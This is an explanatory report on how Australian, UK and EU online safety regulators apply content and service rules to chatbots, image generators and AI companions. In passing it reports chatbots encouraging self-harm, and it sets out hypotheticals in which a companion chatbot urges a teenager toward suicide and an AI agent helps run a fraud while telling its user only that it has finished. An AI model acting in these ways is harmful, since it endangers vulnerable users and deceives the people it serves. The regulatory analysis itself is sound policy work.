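# How online safety regulators are extending their powers to generative AI developers

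## What do online safety regulators do, and why do they now deal with AI developers?

An online safety regulator is a public body whose job is to reduce illegal or harmful content on online services such as social networks, search engines and websites. Governments set up these bodies, or gave older bodies new powers, mostly between 2014 and 2023. At the time, they were worried about content that came from people, such as bullying messages, terrorist videos and intimate photographs that a former partner had put online. Since 2023 the same regulators have also had to deal with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompt. They have largely used legal tools designed for platforms. They now apply these tools to some of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Google.

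### Four regulators

Australia's eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) was the first agency of its kind. The *Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act 2015* created it as the Children's eSafety Commissioner, to run a complaints system for cyberbullying aimed at Australian children. It could ask some social media services to remove such material and order others to do so. Its other early task was to disrupt the circulation of child sexual abuse material, according to eSafety's *What we do*. The government extended its remit to Australians of all ages in 2017, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *eSafety Commissioner*, and Parliament then combined the schemes in the Online Safety Act 2021.

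The UK gave responsibility for regulating online safety to Ofcom, which Parliament had set up in 2002 to regulate telecoms and broadcasting. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children, and Ofcom enforces these duties.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act of 2022 set common rules for how online intermediaries handle illegal content. National authorities enforce much of the act, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are broad harms from the design or use of their services, for example to minors, elections or public health.

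The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took its present form in 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, put it in charge of internet content nationwide. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 gave its authority a firmer basis in statute. The CAC has always had a wider purpose than the other three regulators because its job includes keeping politically unwelcome material offline.

### Three instruments for policing platforms

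Online safety laws were mostly designed for platforms where one person posts content and other people see it. A regulator can act against a particular post, or it can target the platform's systems so that fewer such posts appear and the platform deals with them faster. This gives regulators three instruments, and Australia has the most developed version of each.

A removal notice is a legally binding order to take down a specified piece of content, directed at the parties involved in posting it online. Under Australia's *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Act 2018*, eSafety could send one to the service where an intimate image appeared, the person who posted it, or the company hosting it. Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* allows similar notices to services, hosts and end-users over cyberbullying. It also cut the time platforms have to comply with notices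 about intimate images from 48 hours to 24, according to eSafety's *Platforms and individuals face tougher rules over image-based abuse*.

Codes and standards are binding rules about the systems used across a whole section of the industry. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025) explains how the two differ. Industry associations draft a code, and eSafety registers it if satisfied that it protects the community adequately. If eSafety rejects the draft, it can write a standard itself. eSafety can take a company straight to court for a civil penalty if it breaches a standard, but may first direct it to comply if it breaches a code. The maximum penalty per contravention is 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a corporation, which is A$49.5 million at the December 2025 value of A$330 a unit.

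A transparency notice requires a provider to report to the regulator on its safety measures. In Australia, the questions cover the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a list of steps the government expects services to take. A company faces no penalty for falling short of the Expectations, but failing to answer the questions can cost up to 500 penalty units, or A$825,000 for a corporation by the same calculation. eSafety can publish summaries of the answers and use the answers to decide whether to investigate a breach of a code or standard.

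Ofcom and the Commission can both demand information, and Ofcom also writes codes of practice, but neither relies on orders against single posts as eSafety does. The CAC routinely orders removals.

### Why chatbots and image generators came to their attention

Use has spread quickly, and fastest among the people these regulators were most concerned to protect. In August and September 2026 Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, and it published the results in November as *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The headline figure is that 81% of the children had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among adults, in a separate sample of 2,081 people in Great Britain, the share was 64%. (Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* attaches the 81% to ages 11 to 17, but fuller accounts of the survey give 8 to 17.)

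The Bangladeshi news service bdnews24.com (2026) reported more of the survey's results in a Bengali-language article. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily and 82% weekly. Just over half used them to ask questions and follow their interests, and a similar share used them for schoolwork. Slightly more than a third of those aged 13 to 17 had roleplayed with them, which included asking the chatbot to behave like a person. Among adults, 12% reported talking to an AI character and 8% using chatbots for mental health.

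*When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that 9% of the children who used chatbots did so for company or to have someone to talk to. That is roughly 7% of all the children surveyed, a small share but not negligible given the worry about emotional dependence. The survey records what children say they do and cannot show whether any of it harmed them.

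Adults also rely on these tools for information. In September 2026, Ofcom reported in *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) that a fifth of UK adults use them to follow the news. Even little-known services can have millions of users. A company called Novi runs a service that offers AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate a personal relationship. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

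Regulators became involved well before these figures, through particular cases. In 2023, eSafety received its first reports of students using generative AI to make sexual content in order to bully other students. It published these reports, with advice to the industry, in *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*. Its position statement, *Generative AI*, also covers sexual abuse material made from images of real children, and blackmail with fake sexual images of adults.

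In November 2024, Ofcom published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), which cited the case of a teenager in the United States who died after forming an attachment to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. It also cited a platform where users had built chatbots imitating dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers whose deaths had been widely publicised. A year later, in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), Ofcom referred to reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm or kill themselves. These reports of incidents don't show how often such harm occurs, but they led ministers and the public to ask who was responsible, and the online safety regulator was the obvious body to ask.

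### What changes when the service makes the content

The existing rules for content that users post already cover some AI-generated material. If a user posts a fake AI-generated video on a social network, Ofcom treats it the same way as a video that a person had filmed, whether the user created it on the network or elsewhere.

A private conversation with a chatbot is different because the service writes the answer itself, no third party posts anything, and only the user sees the result. There may be no item at a public address for a removal notice to specify, and nobody else to complain. The user may be the person at risk, or may be pleased with an illegal result. Under UK law, some of these private chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act entirely. Search has moved in the same direction, since tools that used to list web pages now write answers themselves. Ofcom examines this change in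 *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025).

Generative AI also makes illegal imagery harder to detect. Platforms catch much of this imagery by comparing uploads with databases of images that investigators have already verified, and a newly generated image is not in these databases. eSafety accepts that technology for detecting new material may be less accurate than technology for matching known material, and it requires providers to use the former only where appropriate.

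Chatbots can also cause harm without producing any single offending item. Ofcom, the UK regulator, published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), alongside its November 2026 survey. Children of the Digital Age, an online safety education group, takes the paper to mean that harm may come from how an exchange develops over weeks. For example, a child might repeatedly ask a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends, and every reply might be unobjectionable. A regulator whose powers concern illegal or harmful pieces of content can do little in such a case.

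The change helps regulators in one respect. A company that runs an image generator can refuse to make a picture, while a social network can only decide what to do with a photograph after someone has taken and uploaded it.

### One picture, five links

Whether anyone has to refuse a request depends on which company the law covers, and a single image can involve several. Suppose a developer trains an image model, and a hosting site offers it for download. A small company uses the model to build a "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a real person into a fake nude. A man uses the app on a photograph of a colleague and posts the result on a social network, where it spreads. Lawyers and policy people call the first company the model developer and the app company the deployer, meaning the one that offers the public a service built on a model.

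The table sets out roughly where the three instruments apply along this chain in Australia.

| Link | Removal notice | Codes and standards | Transparency notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trains the model | No, since there is no image yet | Mainly through any service it runs itself | Mainly through any service it runs itself |
| Hosting site distributes the model | Poor fit, since a model file is not a picture of anyone | Yes, in a category for model distribution platforms | Yes |
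| Small company runs the app | Only for images that the app stores or displays | Yes | Yes |
| User makes and posts the image | Yes, once he posts it | No | No |
| Social network spreads the image | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three instruments work as intended on the social network, but that is the last point at which anyone can act. By the time a notice arrives, other users may have copied the image, and the app can produce another in seconds. Acting earlier protects more people. If the app refuses such requests, that protects this colleague and everyone else whose photograph its users hold. If the model cannot produce the images at all, no app built on it can use it to make them. But the older powers are more limited at these earlier stages. Under certain conditions, eSafety can act against an app indirectly by requiring an app store to stop offering it, or a search engine to delete a link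 to the most serious class of material, but neither measure changes the underlying model.

Some companies have more than one role in the AI supply chain. OpenAI trains models and runs ChatGPT on them, so it is both developer and deployer. The company behind the chatbot Grok also controls X, the social network where users share pictures Grok generates. By contrast, some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, but offer no service to the public.

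### Duties on outputs, services and models

Regulators' rules for AI companies differ in what they apply to, and much of the dispute over the rules' reach stems from this difference.

A duty on outputs applies to a particular piece of content that already exists, such as the social network's obligation to delete the colleague's picture within 24 hours. Because the duty applies regardless of how the picture was made, it is easy to extend to AI but does little to prevent such pictures from being created.

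A duty on a service concerns how a company runs a product it offers to the public. An app company might have to block certain prompts, check its users' ages, or provide a way to complain. Most of the new rules for generative AI are of this type.

A duty on a model would govern the developer's work before any service exists, including what goes into the training data, which tests the model must pass and whether the developer may release the parameters. The regulators' technical advice covers more of this work than their legal tests do. eSafety considers that a general-purpose model needs classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden kinds) and matching tools on training data, users' prompts and the model's outputs. The app company can filter prompts and outputs, but only the developer could have cleaned the original training data. Yet eSafety tells providers to decide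 whether a service can generate the worst material by assessing the service as they offer it to users.

The gap may matter little in practice for a company like OpenAI, because changing the underlying model may be the easiest way to make its chatbot comply. But it matters a lot for a developer that only supplies models to others. In its position statement on generative AI, last updated in August 2026, eSafety says that technology developers as well as downstream services should help address the harms. This is only an expectation, and a developer with no service of its own can disregard it unless a rule applies to the model or to supplying it.

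## What do Australia's codes and standards require of generative AI services?

Australia's main rules for generative AI services are in an industry standard that eSafety wrote in 2024 after rejecting a draft code from the industry. Several industry codes add duties for AI companions and for the answers that search engines now generate.

### Why eSafety wrote the main rules itself

In April 2022 eSafety asked industry associations to draft codes for eight sections of the online industry, from social networks to device makers. The associations submitted their final drafts in March 2023. eSafety registered six codes but refused the one for messaging, email, gaming and dating services and the one for "designated internet services" (DIS), the legal category for websites and apps that don't fit anywhere else.

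The eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) lists the reasons for the refusal, which mostly concerned stored files and private messages. The DIS draft did not require file storage services to look for known images of child sexual abuse, or to invest in disrupting the trade in them. It also exempted some storage services from enforcing their own terms of use if they considered themselves unable to review what users stored. None of the listed reasons concerned AI. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when the associations submitted their final drafts.

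The refusal allowed eSafety to write standards for both sections of the industry, and it used the DIS standard to cover generative AI. eSafety cited research by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child protection organisation Thorn, which found that people could use image models to make highly realistic child abuse material. In June 2024, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant signed the DIS Standard, whose full title is *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard*. Parliament had until 18 November to disallow it, and it came into force on 22 December, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *New world-first standards set new rules*.

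A dispute about cloud storage therefore determined the legal form of the AI rules, which affects how eSafety can enforce them. A standard is a legislative instrument, so eSafety can go straight to court over a breach. A company that breaches a code risks a penalty only if it then disobeys a written direction to comply, and it can ask eSafety or the Administrative Review Tribunal to review that direction.

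The gap may be smaller in practice, because eSafety describes its approach as graduated and may begin with an informal request or a formal warning under either instrument. At the other extreme, it can ask the Federal Court to order a company to stop providing a service in Australia, but only if the company has broken the rules at least twice in 12 months and the service poses a significant risk to community safety.

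### Class 1 and class 2 material

The categories in the codes and standards come from Australia's classification system for films, games and publications. Class 1 material is anything the Classification Board has refused to classify, or probably would refuse. Class 2 material is legal for adults but unsuitable for children. It includes films rated X18+, which show actual sex between consenting adults, and films rated R18+, which can contain simulated sex and high-impact violence or themes. The categories apply to both real and AI-generated material.

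eSafety split class 1 into three parts so that industry could deal with the worst material first. Class 1A consists of child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B is less extreme crime and violence, along with drug-related material such as detailed instructions for illegal use. Class 1C is pornography that depicts certain fetishes. The DIS Standard covers classes 1A and 1B. A later set of codes, which eSafety calls the Age-Restricted Material Codes, covers class 1C and class 2, and these codes are mainly meant to keep such material away from children.

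### When an AI service counts as "high impact"

The Standard's strictest AI duties apply to a "high impact generative AI DIS". This is a service that uses machine learning models to let users produce material, and that someone could use to generate synthetic "high impact material". For an AI service, high impact material means a film or game that would be rated X18+ or refused classification, or a publication in the equivalent categories. R18+ material is excluded because, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement*, a service that can make some R18+ material is not necessarily more likely to produce anything in classes 1A or 1B.

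Almost any capable image or text model could produce high impact material for a user who tried hard enough, but the category excludes services whose controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial".

The Standard does not define "immaterial". In its guidance, eSafety says that a risk is immaterial if its consequences are likely to be insignificant or if it is very unlikely to occur. eSafety considers the consequences of generating this material to be almost always significant, so the risk is usually immaterial only if users are very unlikely to be able to generate the material on the service as the provider offers it.

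The test for entering the category covers more kinds of material than the AI duties that follow. A site that generates explicit but lawful pornography of adults is in the category because X18+ material counts as high impact, even if the site never produces an illegal image. But most of its additional duties concern child exploitation and terrorism. eSafety is treating the ability to make explicit pornography as a sign that a service could also make abuse material.

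A provider that relies on the exception is still subject to the Standard. It must assess the risk that Australians will use the service to generate, access or share class 1A or 1B material, and assign the service to Tier 1 (high risk), Tier 2 (moderate) or Tier 3 (low). The assessment must consider the AI features and the controls on them. People with relevant expertise must carry it out, and the provider must write down its reasons.

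A provider that has honestly found its service very unlikely to generate high impact material will usually choose Tier 3. All class 1A and 1B material would be refused classification, so it is also high impact material. The provider should therefore also find a low risk of its service generating class 1A or 1B material. The main reason to choose a higher tier would be that users can upload, store or share files.

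Tier 3 services have very few obligations. The provider must give eSafety its risk assessment on request, and must reassess the service before any change that would increase the risk. It must also tell eSafety about new features, unless it reasonably believes they will not significantly increase the risk of generating high impact material.

### What a high impact service must do

A high impact service has many of the same duties as a risky website. The provider must ban class 1A material in its terms of use, investigate complaints, employ enough trained safety staff and close the accounts of repeat offenders. It must also look for known child abuse images and known terrorist material, which for an AI service may mean checking users' prompts.

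Section 22(3) of the eSafety Commissioner's Standard then sets minimum duties specific to generative AI. The provider must:

- prevent its AI features from generating child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material
- regularly review and test its models for the risk that people will use them to generate such material
- promptly adjust the models after testing, and add other protections, to reduce misuse
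- make the model's outputs distinguishable as AI-generated, for example by embedding information about their origin
- show a prominent warning to Australian users who look for images of child sexual abuse
- provide links to reporting or support services with anything it generates from terms associated with child exploitation
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it.

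Read literally, the first duty is very strict, because no known filter stops every prohibited output. The third duty is more realistic and refers only to reducing misuse. The Standard does not reconcile the two, but eSafety says it generally pursues systemic failures rather than isolated incidents. A provider that tests and repairs its model is therefore unlikely to be taken to court over one prohibited image, although the wording would allow it.

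The duties to test models, adjust them and check training data are the closest that Australian online safety law comes to regulating model development. They apply in full to a company that trains a model and runs a high impact service on it. A note to section 22(3) relaxes them for other companies. A provider without enough visibility or control of its model to apply every measure must rely on the measures available to it. The *Explanatory Statement* gives the example of a company that deploys a modified version of someone else's pre-trained model and cannot intervene in the original code or training data.

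That is reasonable, but the duty does not pass to the original developer, because the Standard automatically places companies that supply models to other businesses in Tier 3. In such cases nobody has a duty under section 22(3) to check the original training data.

The provider of a high impact AI service must also run a "development programme" if the service averaged at least one million monthly active users in Australia over the previous calendar year. Each year, the provider must invest in better ways to detect abuse and terrorist material, deter people from making it and reduce the risks of AI-generated class 1 material. Spending must suit the type of service and the size of its audience. The provider must also arrange to work with other organisations, and it may share its tools with other companies, including for free.

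The programme may apply to very few AI services. Most of those with more than a million Australian users are general assistants from large companies, which are best placed to argue that their controls take their services out of the category. A Tier 1 service of the same size must run a similar programme, but one whose provider has assessed it as Tier 3 does not have to.

### What the codes add for search engines and AI companions

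The industry codes cover some AI features that the Standard does not. The codes took effect in stages, and eSafety lists the dates in its guidance.

| Instrument | AI services or features affected | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine code, classes 1A and 1B | AI answers and summaries in search | 12 March 2024 |
| DIS Standard, classes 1A and 1B | Chatbots, image generators and other AI apps | 22 December 2024 |
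| Search engine code, classes 1C and 2 | AI answers and summaries in search | 27 December 2025, with age checks six months later |
| DIS code, classes 1C and 2 | Chatbots, image generators and other AI apps | 9 March 2026 |
| Social media and messaging codes, classes 1C and 2 | AI companions built into these services | 9 March 2026 |

The earlier search code requires a search engine to ensure that its AI features do not return child sexual abuse material. The search engine must also tell users clearly when they are interacting with AI, and make class 1A material, including synthetic material, harder to find. Under the later code, it must explain how its AI answers protect children from pornography and high-impact violence. It must also work to reduce the risks from synthetic material in its results, and must research technology that helps users recognise deepfakes.

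These duties apply to search engines. A service with several functions generally follows the rules for its predominant purpose, so a chatbot that sometimes searches the web would probably remain under the DIS rules.

The age-restricted codes use a different threshold for AI. Their AI category covers services that can generate pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence or instructions for violence. Some of this material is too mild to count under the Standard. Again, a service is outside the category if its controls make the risk immaterial. But under the DIS code, a provider inside the category must also assess its service's risk or accept the highest risk tier.

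High-risk services must use "appropriate age assurance" to establish whether an Australian user is at least 18, and then prevent children from encountering the restricted material. Acceptable methods include photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks and confirmation by a parent. This fills a gap in the Standard, which requires a Tier 1 website to bar children from holding accounts but has no such rule for a high impact AI service.

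For social media and messaging services, the codes define an "AI companion chatbot feature" as one that is designed to simulate personal relationships through human-like conversation and that carries more than an immaterial risk of generating the restricted material. The second condition narrows the codes considerably, because they don't cover a companion that encourages a lonely 14-year-old to talk to it for six hours a day if it is very unlikely to generate that material. These provisions therefore don't address the slow-building harm that Ofcom's paper on AI companions describes.

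### How three services would be classified

The nudify app from the earlier example, which a man used on a photograph of a colleague, meets the first condition because it uses a model to let users produce material. Producing plain nude images of adults might not be enough to meet the second, because eSafety gives high-impact nudity as an example of R18+ material, which does not count. But if the app also works on a photograph of a 15-year-old, the result is child sexual exploitation material, which is class 1A. The app is therefore a high impact service unless it reliably refuses to alter photographs of children and to produce explicit sexual images.

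The app's owner must then block sexual images of children, test the model and mark the output. If the app uses a downloaded model, the owner can cite the note about lack of control to explain why it has not checked the original training data, but it must still filter prompts and outputs. The colleague gets much less protection because the duty to prevent outputs covers only child exploitation and terrorism, so section 22(3) does not require the app to refuse a photograph of an adult. A removal notice would help her more, once the man has posted the picture.

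A "virtual girlfriend" app is a designated internet service if users talk only to the AI and not to each other. eSafety considers such apps more likely to be high-risk, partly because interactivity can increase the impact of material under the classification system. If the app allows explicit sexual roleplay or images, it is probably a high impact service under the Standard. It must then prevent roleplay that sexualises a child, since the definition of child exploitation material includes written descriptions. If the app allows only mild romance and effectively filters out anything stronger, it can fall outside that category. It would also have to pass the same test under the age-restricted code for material such as self-harm content. If a company built the same companion into a social network, the social media code would apply instead.

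A general assistant with good filters also meets the first condition and could in principle meet the second. Suppose the provider tests it thoroughly, finds that users are very unlikely to obtain high impact material, and concludes that the risk is immaterial. The provider then carries out a risk assessment, arrives at Tier 3 and keeps the record, and section 22(3) does not apply.

That conclusion can change quickly. If users find a way round the filters and share it on a forum, the likelihood may no longer be very low, and the service would then enter the category and take on all its duties. The same would happen if the provider let verified adults generate explicit sexual images, even if its filters for images of children were excellent.

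### What industry said and what eSafety changed

eSafety published a draft of the Standard in November 2023, together with one for messaging services, and received 51 written submissions on the pair. Some providers wanted it to remove the AI categories altogether and wait for the government's broader AI reforms. Others asked for narrower or clearer definitions, and some supported dividing duties along the supply chain. Several large companies and industry associations argued that the duties on model developers and on sites that distribute models were disproportionate and unworkable. Children's rights groups were more concerned that the categories should capture the right services. eSafety also asked providers what compliance would cost, but none supplied figures.

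Communications Alliance (2024), the main industry body for Australian communications companies, said even experts who had helped draft the codes struggled to understand the draft standards, especially the one for DIS. It also objected that the drafts treated anyone who makes a service available as its provider, although resellers often have no control over the technology. The note to section 22(3) deals with the same problem for AI services.

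DIGI (2024), an association whose founding members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, made 48 recommendations. It was particularly concerned that the standards differed from the codes its members already followed. It also wanted every duty that required a technological solution to exempt measures that were not technically feasible. The final Standard has such an exemption for detecting known material, including where a measure would weaken encryption. The exemption does not extend to section 22, but that section's general duty to deter and disrupt misuse requires technology only where "appropriate".

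eSafety gave the industry much of what it had asked for on AI. It limited the duties on upstream developers "at this stage", while the market developed and the government considered wider regulation. It removed some duties for model distribution platforms and clarified that a service is not high impact if its safeguards leave only an immaterial risk. So the final Standard concentrates on risky services that consumers use directly, and the exception for well-controlled services is central to its design.

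### Does the exception reward self-assessment?

A critic could say that this lets companies assess themselves. The provider decides whether its risk is immaterial, and it does not have to tell eSafety what it concluded or have anyone else check. If it decides the risk is immaterial, it does not have to test models regularly, mark outputs or check training data. The companies left in the category are those with weak controls, and they may be the least willing to comply.

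There are also good arguments for the exception. It rewards companies for having effective controls, which is what eSafety wants from them. A provider also can't make its service exempt just by saying it is. eSafety can demand the risk assessment, test the service itself and investigate, and it expects providers to show that they comply. If a company has classified its service wrongly, it has been breaching section 22(3) all along, and eSafety can go to court without first issuing a direction. Advance approval would not have been easy to run either, since eSafety did not know how many designated internet services Australians could reach.

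Some of the lost duties matter less than they appear to. A company can hardly know that prohibited outputs are very unlikely without testing its model, so in practice it must keep testing to stay outside the category. Good filters can't replace marking outputs, though. Labels showing that an image is AI-generated would be most useful on the most popular services, which are also the most likely to claim the exception.

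The more serious weakness is that nobody has said how to measure "very low likelihood". If an assistant has one million Australian users who each make 100 requests a month, and one request in ten million produces prohibited material, the assistant will produce about ten prohibited outputs a month. eSafety's guidance refers to the likelihood of this "occurring on the service", which suggests counting across all users. On that reading, hardly any large service could claim the exception. eSafety itself accepts that even general-purpose services with clear prohibitions typically carry some risk that people will get round the safeguards. If the test is instead the chance that a single request or a single determined user succeeds, most large assistants could probably claim the exception.

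The guidance does not specify which of these readings is correct, and it sets no failure rate or standard test. eSafety could resolve much of this uncertainty without changing the law by publishing a test method and the results it would accept. Until it does, a provider and the regulator could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results about whether section 22(3) applies.

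## Which AI chatbots does the UK's Online Safety Act cover?

The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if its users can see one another's content, if it searches the web, or if it can produce pornography. Coverage depends more on how a service works than it does under Australia's Standard, which classifies AI services mainly by what they could generate. Many chatbots meet none of the UK conditions, so the Act gives Ofcom no power over their output. In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers a power to close this gap, and in December they began consulting on how to use it.

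### Three routes into the Act

The Act has separate rules for user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained how these rules apply to generative AI in an open letter in November 2024 and an explainer in December 2025.

A user-to-user service is one where users can encounter content that other users have made or shared. According to Ofcom's letter, a chatbot site qualifies if users can share the chatbot's text, images or videos with each other, or talk to the chatbot together in a group chat. This applies whether the chatbot is the main product or a small part of a social network. A site also qualifies if users can build chatbots and add them to a library for other people to use. Anything these chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. The Act therefore applies to platforms like the one where users built imitations of Molly Russell and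 Brianna Ghey.

A search service lets people search more than one website or database. This includes AI tools that change or add to the results of an existing search engine, and standalone chatbots that provide live results from the web. Ofcom gives the example of a tool that answers a health question using health advice sites and patient forums. A shop's assistant that searches only the shop's own catalogue would not qualify.

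The pornography rules apply to services that publish or display pornographic images, video or audio, including AI tools that generate them. The rules do not cover text, so a chatbot that only writes erotic stories does not appear to fall under them. The duties are also much narrower, because the provider mainly has to keep children out. If an image generator comes under the Act only because it can make pornography, its provider must check users' ages but does not have to assess the risk that adults will use the tool to make images of child abuse.

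According to Ofcom's explainer, the Act does not cover chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search multiple websites or databases for their answers, and cannot generate pornographic content.

### Two chatbots with the same risk

Suppose two companies use the same licensed model to run companion apps called Harbour and Lantern. Harbour can search the live web, and its users can publish characters for others to talk to. Lantern answers only from the model, and each user's conversations are private. A 15-year-old tells one of the chatbots that she wants to die, and after a long conversation it encourages her to end her life.

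Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK and one of the Act's "priority offences". Harbour's provider must assess the risk of such content and take steps to reduce it, and Ofcom can investigate if it does not. Lantern's provider has no such duties, although the model, the conversation and the danger to the girl are the same.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) acknowledges in its press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections. As an example, it says Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images that Grok created, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

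The gap also gives companies a poor incentive. Harbour's provider could take the chatbot outside the Act's scope by removing web search and the character library, without making it any safer. Lantern may even be the riskier design, since no other user can see and report what it writes.

Even Harbour's position is less clear than it looks. In *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, the law firm Taylor Wessing questions whether the output of a chatbot controlled by the provider is regulated content. Ofcom's letter defines user-generated content as something other users can encounter, and a private answer to one person fits that definition badly. If a user built the character, Ofcom clearly treats its output as user-generated. But if the girl was talking to Harbour's own chatbot, the Act could cover the service, while its safety duties might not apply to the answer that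 harmed her.

### What a covered provider must do

Providers of user-to-user and search services must assess the risk of users encountering harmful content, take proportionate measures to reduce and manage that risk, and make such content easy to report. The first assessments, which covered illegal content, were due by mid-March 2025.

The Act requires providers to protect all users from illegal content, and under-18s from material that is harmful or unsuitable for their age. Both sets of duties concern a provider's "systems and processes" (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library, 2026). One bad answer therefore does not necessarily put a chatbot provider in breach, but failing to assess an obvious risk could.

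The children's duties matter particularly for chatbots because much of what might harm a child is legal. A chatbot that gives a 13-year-old tips on extreme dieting, for example, may not be committing or assisting any offence. Ofcom expects user-to-user services that allow the most harmful kinds of material to use "highly effective age assurance" to stop children encountering it. Pornography services must meet the same standard.

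Bringing chatbots under the Act may not be enough to protect children. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords committee examining the Act, cited an Ofcom report on children's exposure to harmful content in November 2026. The report found no significant change nine months after the children's duties took effect, although that is a short time in which to judge them.

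### How far Ofcom's codes deal with generative AI

Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures for meeting the duties. A provider that follows the relevant measures counts as complying, but it can use other methods that also meet the duties.

Ofcom's open letter highlighted several measures from the draft codes that would help with generative AI, including naming a senior person responsible for compliance, running a complaints process and employing enough trained moderators to take down illegal posts quickly. A complaints process works as well for a chatbot as for a social network, but fast removal is much less useful because the user has already read the chatbot's answer by the time a moderator could see it.

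Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, adds further measures to the codes, some of which are better suited to generative AI. Ofcom recommends that certain providers use technology to detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images, which would help with newly generated images that matching tools miss. It also recommends banning users who generate child sexual exploitation and abuse content, as well as those who upload or share it. A provider could therefore have to act against someone who made an image with its tool but never posted it.

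Other measures in the statement relate less directly to AI. Ofcom wants more services to use matching technology for known child abuse images, and has added matching for terrorist content. Banning a user does not stop the model from making the same image for someone else, and none of the main measures Ofcom lists requires a provider to check training data, test the model regularly or adjust it after a failure, as Australia's section 22(3) does for high impact services.

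The new measures must pass through Parliament before they take effect. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using detection technology for a wider range of harms. But improvements to the codes will not affect an app like Lantern until ministers use their new power.

### The power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026

The government decided to act after the Grok scandal exposed the limits of Ofcom's powers. It added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, a broad bill that was already well advanced in Parliament. The House of Lords went further on 18 March 2026, approving amendments that would have made it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* by the law firm RPC. RPC expected the government to oppose the amendments in the House of Commons because it preferred to extend the Online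 Safety Act.

The bill became law on 29 April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act, which lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of that Act except its definition of "harm" and related terms. The amendments must serve to reduce the risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Ministers can use the power to:

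- give AI providers the same illegal content duties as user-to-user or search services, or similar ones
- require providers to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content
- apply the Act's rules on fraudulent advertising to them
- let Ofcom demand information from them, charge them fees, write codes for them and fine them
- exempt some kinds of service, or set thresholds that decide which ones have duties
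- include services based abroad that have sufficient links with the UK.

The definition of an "AI service" covers any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service this is. Ministers can therefore write rules for AI features on services the Act already covers, as well as for services outside it. They could settle the doubt about Harbour's own chatbot and bring Lantern under the Act at the same time.

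The purposes of the power are narrower, because the duties listed in section 216A come from the Act's rules on illegal content, not its rules on protecting children from legal but harmful material. The power would probably not cover the dieting advice, or a companion chatbot that makes a teenager dependent on it without breaking the law. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex who advises the Online Safety Act Network, attributes this to the use of a crime bill. Its clauses had to concern illegal activity, while the problems with chatbots include mental health and addiction. "So you end up with a partial solution," she told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*.

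The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which also passed in April, may fill some of the gaps by letting ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features. In its consultation on children's wellbeing online, the government asked about minimum ages and time limits for AI chatbots, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that upcoming restrictions will ban sexual conversations between chatbots and children and require breaks for users under 18.

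### The December 2026 consultation

The government's consultation on section 216A runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027. Ministers have already decided to close the gap, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), and are asking which services the regulations should cover and what providers should have to do.

The proposals go well beyond chatbots. DCMS lists image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, and The News International adds code generators. It describes the services as "user-facing", which suggests that the duties would apply to the deployer. OpenAI, for example, would have duties because it provides ChatGPT, not simply because it trains models.

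Section 216A refers to facilitating offences as well as to illegal content because some AI tools act for their users. For example, someone might ask an AI agent to find elderly people's email addresses and send them all an offer of a fake investment. Each email might look harmless on its own, and the agent might show its user only a message that it has finished. A rule that covered only illegal content would be hard to apply here, even though the agent has clearly helped to commit fraud.

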